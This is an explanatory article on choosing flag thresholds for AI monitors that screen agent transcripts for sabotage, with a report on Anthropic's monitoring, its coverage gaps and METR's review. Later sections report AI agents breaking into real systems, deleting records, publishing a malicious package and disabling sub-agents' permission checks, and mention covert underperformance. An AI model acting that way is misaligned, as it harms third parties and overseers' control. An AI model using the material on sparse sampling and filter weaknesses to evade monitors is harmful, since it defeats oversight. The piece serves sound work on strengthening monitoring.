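# Setting alarm thresholds for AI oversight monitors when sabotage is rare

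## How a flag threshold works when sabotage is rare

AI developers now give much of their own programming and research to agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, writing code, running commands and reading the results. An agent might hide a flaw in a program, distort the result of a safety experiment, or copy files somewhere they should not go. Researchers call deliberate harm of this kind sabotage. No company has enough staff to read everything its agents do, so a second system, called a monitor, reads it first and flags what looks suspicious. The monitor is usually an AI model too.

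A monitor reads the transcript of an agent's run, which contains the agent's instructions, its reasoning where available, its actions and their results. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi's *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the monitor gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10, often the average of several readings. The operator chooses a threshold, and any transcript that scores at or above it is flagged. A flag may send the transcript to another automatic check or to a person, or it may stop the agent. An offline monitor reads activity after it has happened, while a blocking monitor checks each action before it runs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has expanded offline monitoring to cover most of its internal use of frontier agents.

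However good the monitor is, the threshold is hard to set because sabotage is very rare and people can examine only a tiny part of the traffic.

### Sensitivity, false positives and the curve between them

In practice, sabotage and innocent work can get the same score, so no threshold separates them perfectly. If sabotage always scored 9 and innocent work always scored 3, any threshold in between would work. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the problem with a simplified example of glaucoma, an eye disease that often comes with high eye pressure. In the example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 means the eye is diseased and a reading of 5 means it is healthy, but a reading from 10 to 40 could come from either. A doctor who treats every reading of 30 or more as positive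 will miss some diseased eyes and flag some healthy ones. Lowering the cut-off to 20 catches more disease but also flags more healthy eyes.

Two rates describe what a threshold does. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the false-positive rate and the miss rate, which is the share of real cases not flagged, for 22 language models acting as monitors. It used 3,010 samples, half showing misbehaviour and half showing innocent answers to the same tasks. Across most of the models, fewer misses went with more false alarms. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts, so each in effect had a threshold that nobody had chosen.

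When a monitor gives a numerical score, the operator can choose the threshold for flagging. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from the theory of detecting electronic signals. The curve runs from a threshold so strict that the monitor flags nothing, where both rates are zero, to one so loose that it flags everything, where both are 100%. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line between those ends, and a better monitor's curve bows above it. A common summary is the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen real case of sabotage scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

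For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues had a human expert carry out AI safety experiments, some honestly and some with deliberate flaws. People with AI assistance then spent 90 minutes on each record and estimated the probability of sabotage. Counting every answer of 54% or more as a flag gave a sensitivity of 51% and a false-positive rate of 31%. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised sensitivity to 82%, but it also raised the false-positive rate to 73%. The area under the curve was 0.59. No threshold works well on a curve that poor, because changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

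### Why nearly every flag is false

Neither rate depends on how common sabotage is. But the person who opens a flagged transcript wants to know how likely it is to contain real sabotage. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are real cases. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all transcripts that contain sabotage.

Take an invented programme. A company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a week, and 10 of them contain sabotage, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. The monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which sounds respectable. It flags 8 of the 10 real cases. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 innocent transcripts, about 10,000. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts this in general form. With p for the base rate:

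positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

For the invented programme, that comes to 0.000008 / (0.000008 + 0.0099999), or about 0.08%, so roughly one flag in 1,250 is a case of sabotage. A flagged transcript is 80 times more likely to contain sabotage than one picked at random, but the chance is still small because sabotage is so rare.

Now suppose the company can review 50 transcripts a week, roughly the number that Anthropic's pipeline passes to its researchers. If reviewers draw 50 at random from the 10,008 flags, they will come across a real case about once every 25 weeks, during which there will have been 250 sabotaged transcripts. To reduce the flags to a number they can read, the false-positive rate has to be near 0.005%, which is 50 in a million and 200 times lower than the monitor's 1%. Raising the sensitivity from 80% to 100%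 would hardly help, because it would add only two real cases to about ten thousand flags.

A stricter threshold lowers sensitivity but can still be a much better choice. Suppose that at 0.005% the monitor catches only 3 of the 10 real cases. It also raises about 50 false flags, so the list is short enough for reviewers to check nearly all of it. The programme then finds around 70 times as much sabotage as it did when it drew at random from the longer list.

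Stefan Axelsson gave an early statement of this problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He considered a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting about ten records. He calculated that even if a detector never misses, its false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alarms falls to 58%. If false alarms grow to 100 a day, the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited far more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise an attack. Several of the detectors whose published results he collected had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

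Drawing on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson also thought that most people would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time, though he knew of no experiments on this in computer security. Even the improved version of the invented programme falls far short of that standard, with only 3 real flags in 53. The comparison is a little unfair, because he had in mind one security officer with other duties, while a team whose whole job is to read flags expects most of them to be false. Still, reviewers who find something real in only one file out of 18 may well start to skim.

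Test results can hide this problem because tests contain far more sabotage than real traffic. Just over half of the records in the audit experiment contained planted flaws. Shenoy and colleagues calculated that at a base rate of 1%, only about 1.6% of the flags at a 50% cut-off would be correct, and 1% is a thousand times the base rate of the invented programme. The share of flags that are correct depends on how much misuse the benchmark's builders include, so Pramod and colleagues avoid any measure that uses it and report sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate instead.

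A false-positive rate also means very little without a unit, because a monitor may score each action an agent takes while people review whole transcripts. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one. By the same arithmetic, the invented programme, with 100 actions in a transcript, would need a false-positive rate of about 0.00005% per action to achieve 0.005% per transcript.

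### The cost rule and the capacity rule

The two standard ways to choose a point on the curve are to weigh its drawbacks against its benefits and to start from the number of cases people can review.

For the first, let C be the cost of flagging an innocent transcript and B the net benefit of catching a real case. If the chance that a particular transcript contains sabotage is q, flagging it brings in qB on average and costs (1 − q)C. Flagging therefore pays when

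q / (1 − q) > C / B

The left side is the odds of sabotage, given the score. Bayes' rule splits those odds into two parts, the odds before anyone looked and the strength of the evidence:

q / (1 − q) = (p / (1 − p)) × L

Here L is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often sabotage produces a given score than innocent work does. In the glaucoma picture the curve for diseased eyes is about twice as high as the curve for healthy eyes at a pressure of 30, so L is 2 there. At 20 it is about one half. Putting the two lines together gives the cost rule. Flag when

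L > ((1 − p) / p) × (C / B)

Swets and colleagues credit the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it for signal detection in 1954. The original has the same structure but four terms, because leaving an innocent case alone may also bring a benefit and missing a real one may do harm. The likelihood ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve at the corresponding point, so the rule sets the threshold where the curve has the required slope. When half of all cases are real and a catch matters twice as much as a false alarm, the required slope is one half, which is a lenient threshold. In the diagnostic work that Swets and colleagues knew, slopes ranged from about 5 down to one fifth. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and equal stakes, the required slope is 99,999, a likelihood ratio that hardly any score reaches.

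The capacity rule leaves the stakes out. It fixes the highest false-positive rate that the reviewers can handle and takes whatever threshold gives the most sensitivity within that limit:

maximise sensitivity, subject to false-positive rate ≤ α

In the invented programme, α is about 50 in 1,000,000. Gao sets out both rules for AI monitors and uses the second. Pramod and colleagues also use the second because, they argue, review capacity fixes the false-positive rate in practice and nobody starts from a target for the share of correct flags. Review capacity has to cover the correct flags as well as the false ones, but when sabotage is this rare, the correct flags add only a handful. If the score ranks transcripts by their likelihood ratio, both rules flag them in the same order and differ only in how far down the list they go.

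An operator can apply the capacity rule without knowing the base rate, because scores from ordinary innocent traffic are enough to find the threshold. With an offline monitor, the operator can simply sort the week's transcripts by score and read the top 50. A blocking monitor needs its threshold before the action arrives, so the operator has to set it from a large enough sample of earlier traffic. By the formula Gao uses, an operator needs at least 59 independent innocent cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms under 5%, and about 60,000 cases if the limit is 0.005%. The formula assumes that future traffic resembles the sample.

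The rule can fail if the scores are too coarse. One monitor that Pramod and colleagues built gave the highest possible score to about a quarter of the innocent transcripts in one of their tests. Any threshold that flagged anything would flag all of those too, so the monitor had no usable threshold even at their generous limit of 10%. A limit of 0.005% is much harder to meet. If one innocent transcript in a thousand scores a full 10, the invented programme has 1,000 transcripts with the same score, but can flag only 50 and would have to choose them at random.

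### Which rule binds

Suppose that a review costs $100 and that catching a case of sabotage averts $100 million of damage. Then C / B is one in a million, and any transcript with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of sabotage is worth reviewing. An unread transcript already has a 1 in 100,000 chance, so a $100 review averts an expected $1,000 of damage. The cost rule therefore sets the flag threshold at a likelihood ratio of only 0.1. People would have to read nearly every transcript, including those whose scores are several times more typical of innocent work than of sabotage, at a cost approaching $100 million a week.

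The company in the example can review 50 transcripts, at a total cost of $5,000. It runs out of capacity long before the reviews stop being worth their cost, so the capacity rule sets the threshold. The company can still use the cost rule to decide whether to hire more reviewers. If the fiftieth transcript on the list has a 1% chance of being real sabotage, reading it is worth $1 million, and the fifty-first is probably worth nearly as much. That favors hiring, but lowering the threshold without hiring would only lengthen the queue.

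These calculations rest on guesses, and the $100 million figure is the least certain, because sabotage could do anything from causing a catastrophe to wasting an engineer's afternoon. With the original monitor, which raises 10,000 false flags for 8 real ones, reading every flag costs about $1 million a week, or $125,000 for each real case. If a catch is worth less than that, the cost rule binds first and requires a stricter threshold than 1%. At $10,000 a catch, a transcript would be worth reading only if it had at least a 1% chance of containing sabotage.

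The base rate is also uncertain. Shenoy and colleagues note that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, although some have shown signs of covert underperformance, so 10 cases a week may be far too high an estimate. If each catch is worth $100 million, that estimate has a lot of room for error, because the average flag from the original monitor would still be worth $100 if sabotage were 800 times rarer.

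The calculation has so far assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. In the audit experiment, people with 90 minutes and AI assistance fully identified a given flaw only 17% of the time. Those were subtle research flaws introduced by an expert, and a stolen file is presumably easier to recognise. If we use the 17% figure anyway and assume that a 90-minute review costs $300, flagging a case of sabotage is worth $17 million on average. Reviewing unflagged transcripts at random is then no longer worth the cost, but the average flag from the original monitor is still worth about $13,600. There are 10,000 such flags and only 50 review places, so review capacity is still the limiting factor. This conclusion holds even if most of the inputs are wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred, provided that a typical catch prevents serious damage. Such errors would change the exact threshold given by the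 cost rule, so it shouldn't be quoted to two decimal places.

### Adding a second stage

A programme that cannot get to 0.005% with one monitor can put a second one behind it. This is two-stage screening: a cheap test on everything, then a more exact test on what the first one flags. Medicine has long worked this way, for instance in testing for HIV. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, makes the economic case for it. Because the second test sees only the first test's positives, it can be slower and more expensive. A case counts as positive only if both tests say so, which gives two short formulas:

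combined sensitivity = sensitivity of stage one × sensitivity of stage two

combined false-positive rate = false-positive rate of stage one × false-positive rate of stage two

The programme can add a stronger model after the original monitor to read each flagged transcript at length. If this model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the two together have a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 0.004%. Each week, the programme misses about one more real case but removes 9,960 false flags, so the remaining flags fit into the 50 places.

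| Transcripts remaining each week | Sabotaged | Innocent | Chance that one is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any monitoring | 10 | 999,990 | 1 in 100,000 |
| After stage one | 8 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,250 |
| After stage two, independent errors | 7.2 | about 40 | about 1 in 7 |
| After stage two, if it wrongly flags a tenth of stage one's false flags | 7.2 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 140 |

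The last row shows how fragile the result is. Multiplying the rates is correct only if the two tests err independently. An innocent transcript that the first test wrongly flags must be no more likely than other innocent transcripts to be flagged by the second, and sabotage that the first test misses must be no more likely than other sabotage to be missed by the second. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, medical writers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers do not usually report how their tests depend on each other. For repeated tests, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls positive correlation the more plausible assumption and recommends trying a range of values for the correlation when nobody has measured it.

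AI monitors' errors can be correlated because some innocent work looks alarming to any reader, such as the attack code an agent legitimately writes to test its own company's defences. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, corrects for correlation by adding a covariance term to each product. The term is zero when the errors are independent and grows as they coincide. In the last row of the table, it is only 0.00096 for innocent transcripts, but it multiplies the false flags by 25. Correlation can also increase sensitivity, but here it could raise it from 72% to at most 80%.

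*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on a labelling task and found that together they carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The evidence is divided on whether using a different company's model for the second stage helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer, and between models that were individually more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models judging which of two answers is better, found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one, although mixing leading commercial models with openly downloadable ones helped.

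These experiments give reason to doubt that the two stages' errors are independent, but none involved sabotage, so they don't provide a rate that an operator could use instead. An operator can measure that rate by running the second stage on innocent transcripts that the first stage has flagged, rather than on a random sample of innocent work. The share that the second stage also flags, multiplied by the first stage's false-positive rate, is the combined false-positive rate, whether or not the errors are independent.

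## Anthropic's routine monitoring of its own agents

Anthropic runs a two-stage system of this kind on its own agents and describes it in an appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026). The report is the company's second assessment of the catastrophic risks its models pose. It was published on 14 August and covers February to July. A cybersecurity blogger highlights the appendix's main figures in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), including the share of traffic that the monitors read and the number of transcripts that reach a person.

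### What the monitors read

Two Claude models do the first reading, after the agent has acted. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only completions, the text that an agent writes. Claude Opus 4.8 also reads the prompt, which contains the instructions and results that the agent was responding to. How much they read depends on where the traffic comes from. Much of the traffic comes from scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent by running its commands (tool calls) and returning the results. Some of the traffic includes extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

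| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking completions from common agent scaffolds | Opus 4.6, completion only | All |
| Extended-thinking completions with signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, completion only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Opus 4.8, prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, prompt and completion | 0.2% |
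| All other traffic | Opus 4.8, prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The two monitors can overlap. When an engineer uses a common coding agent, Opus 4.6 may read everything the agent writes with extended thinking while Opus 4.8 reads a quarter of its impactful tool calls.

In most agent work the completion is far shorter than the prompt, so reading only the completion takes little compute, but it may not show why the agent acted. An agent's command to delete a database looks the same whether or not an engineer asked for it, unless the agent mentions the request in its reasoning. A monitor that doesn't see the prompt will either flag many legitimate deletions or miss some that nobody wanted. Opus 4.8 can check the prompt for the request, but it has to read much more text per call, which is presumably why it reads only a sample.

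The percentages are also hard to compare with a share of transcripts. According to the blogger, Opus 4.8 at some point reads roughly half of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) in agent scaffolds, about twice the share expected from a 25% sample. This is probably because each call's prompt includes the earlier part of the run, so a monitor that reads one sampled call also reads much of what came before. If Anthropic samples calls independently, Opus 4.8 has a 94% chance of reading at least one call from a run with ten impactful ones (1 − 0.75¹⁰). With a 0.2% sample, the chance for a run of 100 calls is only 18%.

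The August appendix has a wider scope than Anthropic's February account, which described automatic offline monitoring under headings about its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside entries on checks of code changes, security monitoring and what staff notice in ordinary use. The appendix has separate parts on other internal traffic, on training and evaluation runs, and on tests of the monitors themselves. Anthropic's 31 August announcement of a further expansion gave no new sampling rates, and a monitor that "covers" a kind of traffic may still read only a small sample of it. Anthropic also admitted that, although it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

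### Traffic outside the system

The August report describes an incident involving unmonitored agents. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI, and its offline monitors did not cover that use either. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster, which Anthropic discovered because the jobs were missing.

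Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The first agent had started the others with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented that step, though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. The damage in this case was obvious, whereas a subtle flaw in a safety experiment would have gone unnoticed.

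Gaps like this can last a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another gap from the same document, in a system meant to stop people from misusing the models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from outside contractors who rate the models' answers. The fault also stopped the system from logging flags. When Anthropic later ran a model over the transcripts it had kept, the model flagged 62 that were not deliberate tests, and the company found no worrying misuse among them. But for eleven months, the lack of flags had looked like a lack of misuse. A separate count of the transcripts a monitor has read for each kind of traffic would expose such a gap much sooner than a count of flags.

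### From a flag to a reviewer

A second automatic stage filters out false positives from both monitors. About 50 transcripts a week pass this filter and go to Anthropic's AI control researchers, who study how to safely use AI models that may be working against their users. If each transcript took 90 minutes to review, as in Shenoy and colleagues' audit experiment, the weekly load would be 75 hours, or about two full-time jobs, which is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size.

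The figure of 50 measures the researchers' workload, not how much sabotage the system catches. They would have just as many transcripts to review if the filter chose 50 at random instead of the 50 most alarming. If they find no sabotage, either there was none or the filter didn't pass it on.

Reviewers can also dismiss correct flags, as Anthropic found in a related system that checks its tasks for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for success. Some of these tasks were broken or let the model earn the reward without doing the work. Automated monitors flagged suspect tasks and people had to judge each flag, but by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than the company could filter or fix them. Anthropic writes that in some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.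 The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

During a freeze of about a month in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its production training and reinstated them only after repairs. So false flags cannot have been nearly as common there as they are in a search for sabotage, where reviewers who expect one flag in hundreds to be real have far more reason to dismiss what they see.

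### Detection as a product of four rates

Confirmed sabotage is too rare to test a monitor on, so companies use synthetic attacks instead. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, both Anthropic and OpenAI construct transcripts containing harmful actions a misaligned model might take, then check whether the monitor flags them.

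A synthetic attack can fail to produce an alarm at several points, so a single "catch rate" is ambiguous. Let f be the share of attacks that the first stage flags, r the share of those flagged attacks that the filter passes on to a person, and h the share of the attacks reaching a person that the reviewer recognises. Let c be coverage, the share of real traffic that the monitor reads at all. Then

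overall detection = c × f × r × h

Suppose a company constructs 200 attacks and feeds them all to the monitor. The first stage flags 160, the filter passes on 120 of those, and reviewers recognise 90 of those as attacks. So f is 80%, r is 75% and h is 75%. The company could truthfully report a catch rate of 80% (attacks flagged), 60% (attacks that reach a reviewer) or 45% (attacks that a reviewer recognises). None of these rates includes coverage, because the company gave every attack to the monitor. If the monitor reads a quarter of real traffic, the system detects about 11% of similar attacks in that traffic.

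The next table applies these invented rates to the shares of traffic that Anthropic's monitors read. The third column assumes that the company lowers the first threshold until the monitor flags every attack it reads, and that the filter and the reviewers perform as well as before.

| Share of traffic read | Detection at the original threshold | Detection if the first stage flags every attack it reads | Detection with perfect monitors and reviewers |
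|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 11% | 14% | 25% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 0.09% | 0.11% | 0.2% |
| 0.02% | 0.009% | 0.011% | 0.02% |

The threshold affects only the traffic that the monitor reads. At 0.2% coverage, even a perfect monitor with perfect reviewers would miss 499 attacks out of 500. The figures in the third column are also too generous, because a threshold that loose would produce more false flags than the filter and the reviewers could handle.

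Reading all the traffic with a strict threshold catches more sabotage than reading a small sample with a looser one, even when reviewers get the same number of flags. In the invented programme from the previous section, the monitor read all 1,000,000 transcripts with the strict threshold, raised about 50 false flags and caught 3 of the 10 real cases. If it read only a random 0.5% of the transcripts, the company could use the looser threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1%, and still get about 50 false flags. Sensitivity would rise from 30% to 80%, but the sample would contain an average of only 0.05 sabotaged transcripts, so the monitor would catch an average of 0.04 cases a week, 1/75 of the number it catches with full coverage.

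The result holds more generally. Let M be the number of transcripts and N the number of false flags that reviewers can handle. With coverage c, the highest affordable false-positive rate is α = N / (cM). Writing s(α) for the sensitivity at that rate, the share of all sabotage that the monitor flags is

c × s(α) = (N / M) × (s(α) / α)

N and M are fixed, so only the ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate matters. This ratio is the slope of the line from the bottom-left corner of the ROC curve to the chosen point, and on any curve that bows upwards, the line gets flatter as α increases. Reading more transcripts and flagging more strictly is therefore at least as good as reading fewer and flagging loosely. If the scores are so coarse that a strict threshold means picking at random among tied transcripts, wider coverage neither helps nor hurts.

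Sampling therefore makes sense only as a way to save on the cost of running the monitor. That cost may be large, because Opus 4.8 now reads 0.2% of the traffic it samples and would have to do 500 times as much work to read all of it. A cheaper first scan could extend coverage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) used one to search 481 million transcripts.

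The best argument for sampling is that a model that habitually sabotages its work gives the monitor many chances to catch it, and one confirmed case would lead the company to look for others. With the invented rates and 25% coverage, six independent acts are enough to make at least one detection more likely than not. With 0.2% coverage, it takes about 770. Sampling is therefore reasonable for detecting habitual sabotage but weak against a single act that does serious harm. The calculation also assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each act. Enough repetition will make up for low coverage, but it does not help if the monitor never recognises that kind of sabotage.

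Average coverage across all traffic can mislead because coverage differs so much between kinds of traffic. Coverage matters where sabotage happens, and nobody knows beforehand where that will be. A company will read most where it expects trouble, and it may guess wrong. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents behind the change in the company's risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

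### What outsiders can work out

GovAI examined what Anthropic and OpenAI had published before the August report and concluded that outsiders could not judge how well either company's offline monitoring works overall. As far as its researchers knew, no other developer had published anything on the subject.

They objected that Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks survived the later filters and reached a person. In the terms used above, Anthropic had published f without r. The omission matters because the filters are meant to discard most flags. If the first stage catches 95% of attacks, the share that reaches a person could still be 90% or 5%. The filters may also be weakest on subtle sabotage, since they are designed to remove flags that a closer look seems to explain away.

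OpenAI offered different evidence, reporting that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This would be a good test if employees came across a representative sample of misbehaviour, but GovAI points out that it shows little if they notice only the obvious cases. For example, there might be 20 blatant cases and 80 subtle ones, with employees reporting 10 of the blatant ones. A monitor that catches every blatant case and a tenth of the subtle ones would flag all 10 reported cases but only 28 of the 100 overall. The number of reports matters too. Even if the 10 were a representative sample, flagging all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor's sensitivity is above 74%.

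GovAI makes five recommendations that together would let outsiders fill in most of the equation. The first is that companies should publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, which is c. Anthropic's August report gives coverage rates of this kind. Companies should also publish the fraction of synthetic attacks that the system sends to a person (f × r) and the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, which is close to h. The fourth recommendation is to report the delay between an attack and its detection. The equation doesn't include time, but an offline monitor that detects a stolen file a month late doesn't prevent much. Finally, GovAI wants companies to use synthetic attacks similar to those a real misaligned model would attempt, because otherwise the measured rates mean little.

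That last condition is the hardest to check. A company can measure every other quantity on its own systems, but no one has a set of real examples of sabotage by advanced models to compare with the imitations. The catch rate also depends heavily on the kind of attack. An agent that copies secret files to an outside server leaves a command that most readers would find alarming, whereas the assisted auditors studied by Shenoy and colleagues flagged only about half of the flawed research at their standard cut-off. A company could get almost any catch rate by changing the mix of blatant and subtle attacks in its test set, so separate results for each type of attack would be more useful than an average.

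The survival rate also varies from week to week. If reviewers can read only 50 transcripts, whether an attack reaches them depends partly on how suspicious that week's innocent traffic looks. A company won't measure this effect if it tests its filter on synthetic attacks alone. It could instead mix the attacks into ordinary traffic without telling the reviewers, which would measure f, r and h together under realistic conditions. Each planted attack would displace another transcript, so planting 5 a week would use a tenth of Anthropic's current 50. But reviewers would sometimes find something, which might keep them from skimming.

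### The risk rating and METR's verdict

Monitoring is one part of a larger argument about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. In February Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as very low. In an April update on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still called the overall risk very low, "but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to low.

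Anthropic raised the rating in August mainly because of evidence from outside its own monitoring. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. In ten of the runs an agent acted on its own against real targets. Claude Mythos 5, running without its normal safeguards, took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published. It raised the rating as a precaution, though it acknowledged that its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

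Anthropic's *Risk Report* sets out those arguments in eight claims. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do great harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist without its knowledge. Safeguards such as monitoring matter most for the claims about what would happen if a model were misaligned. Anthropic considers it likely that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. It is less confident about severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects everything a model does, and says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case, where a company would depend most on a monitor.

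METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning twice in 2026. In March, METR (2026) assessed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. In particular, METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was confident that the risk was low partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

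*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's verdict on the August report. The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

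Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their agreement with the rating is therefore little evidence that the monitors work well, and a rating that depends on limited capabilities becomes harder to defend as models get stronger. Anthropic had already written in its April update that it would need to make faster progress on reducing risks to keep them low.

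## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching old transcripts two days later for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's routine monitoring had not revealed any such cases.

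### The first scan

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment, built by the outside company Irregular, connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the first scan, which covered 141,006 runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, the scan found three incidents. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

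To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the records. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for METR. They scanned it and found a fourth incident, from January. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the first three incidents were the only ones. The company disclosed the fourth a week later.

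| Model | Runs | What it did | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public source of most Python software, and used login details leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated system after its own target shut down, then stopped when it recognised a real company | July |
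| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into a third party's machine after trying and failing to abandon an impossible task | August |

No change of threshold would have found the January incident in the first scan, because coverage of that set of transcripts was zero.

The incidents are also not quite sabotage. Anthropic attributes them to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The models kept working on their assigned exercise and never tried to conceal what they had done, which made them easier to find than agents that hide their actions would be.

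### The wider search

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many non-cybersecurity evaluations, reinforcement learning tasks, and the logs of agents started by other agents. A first stage scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents, which spanned seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

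The first stage therefore escalated about 1.9% of the transcripts. There was one incident run for every 69 million transcripts searched and one for every 1.3 million escalated. The invented programme, with 10 sabotaged transcripts in a million, has a base rate nearly 700 times the rate among all transcripts searched.

The first scan had six incident runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, a much higher rate than in the search for addresses. Anthropic had chosen those runs because it expected trouble in them, which raised the rate but also left out the January incident.

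Even after the first stage, the second had to be extremely selective. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.4% of the escalated transcripts, the rate assumed for the second stage of the invented programme, people would have had 36,800 transcripts to read. That would take 14 years at 50 a week, the pace of Anthropic's routine reviews. A rate of 0.005% would have left 460 transcripts, which would take about nine weeks. Anthropic does not say how many transcripts Claude passed on to people, so outsiders cannot tell how selective the second stage was.

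### Why the first threshold could be so low

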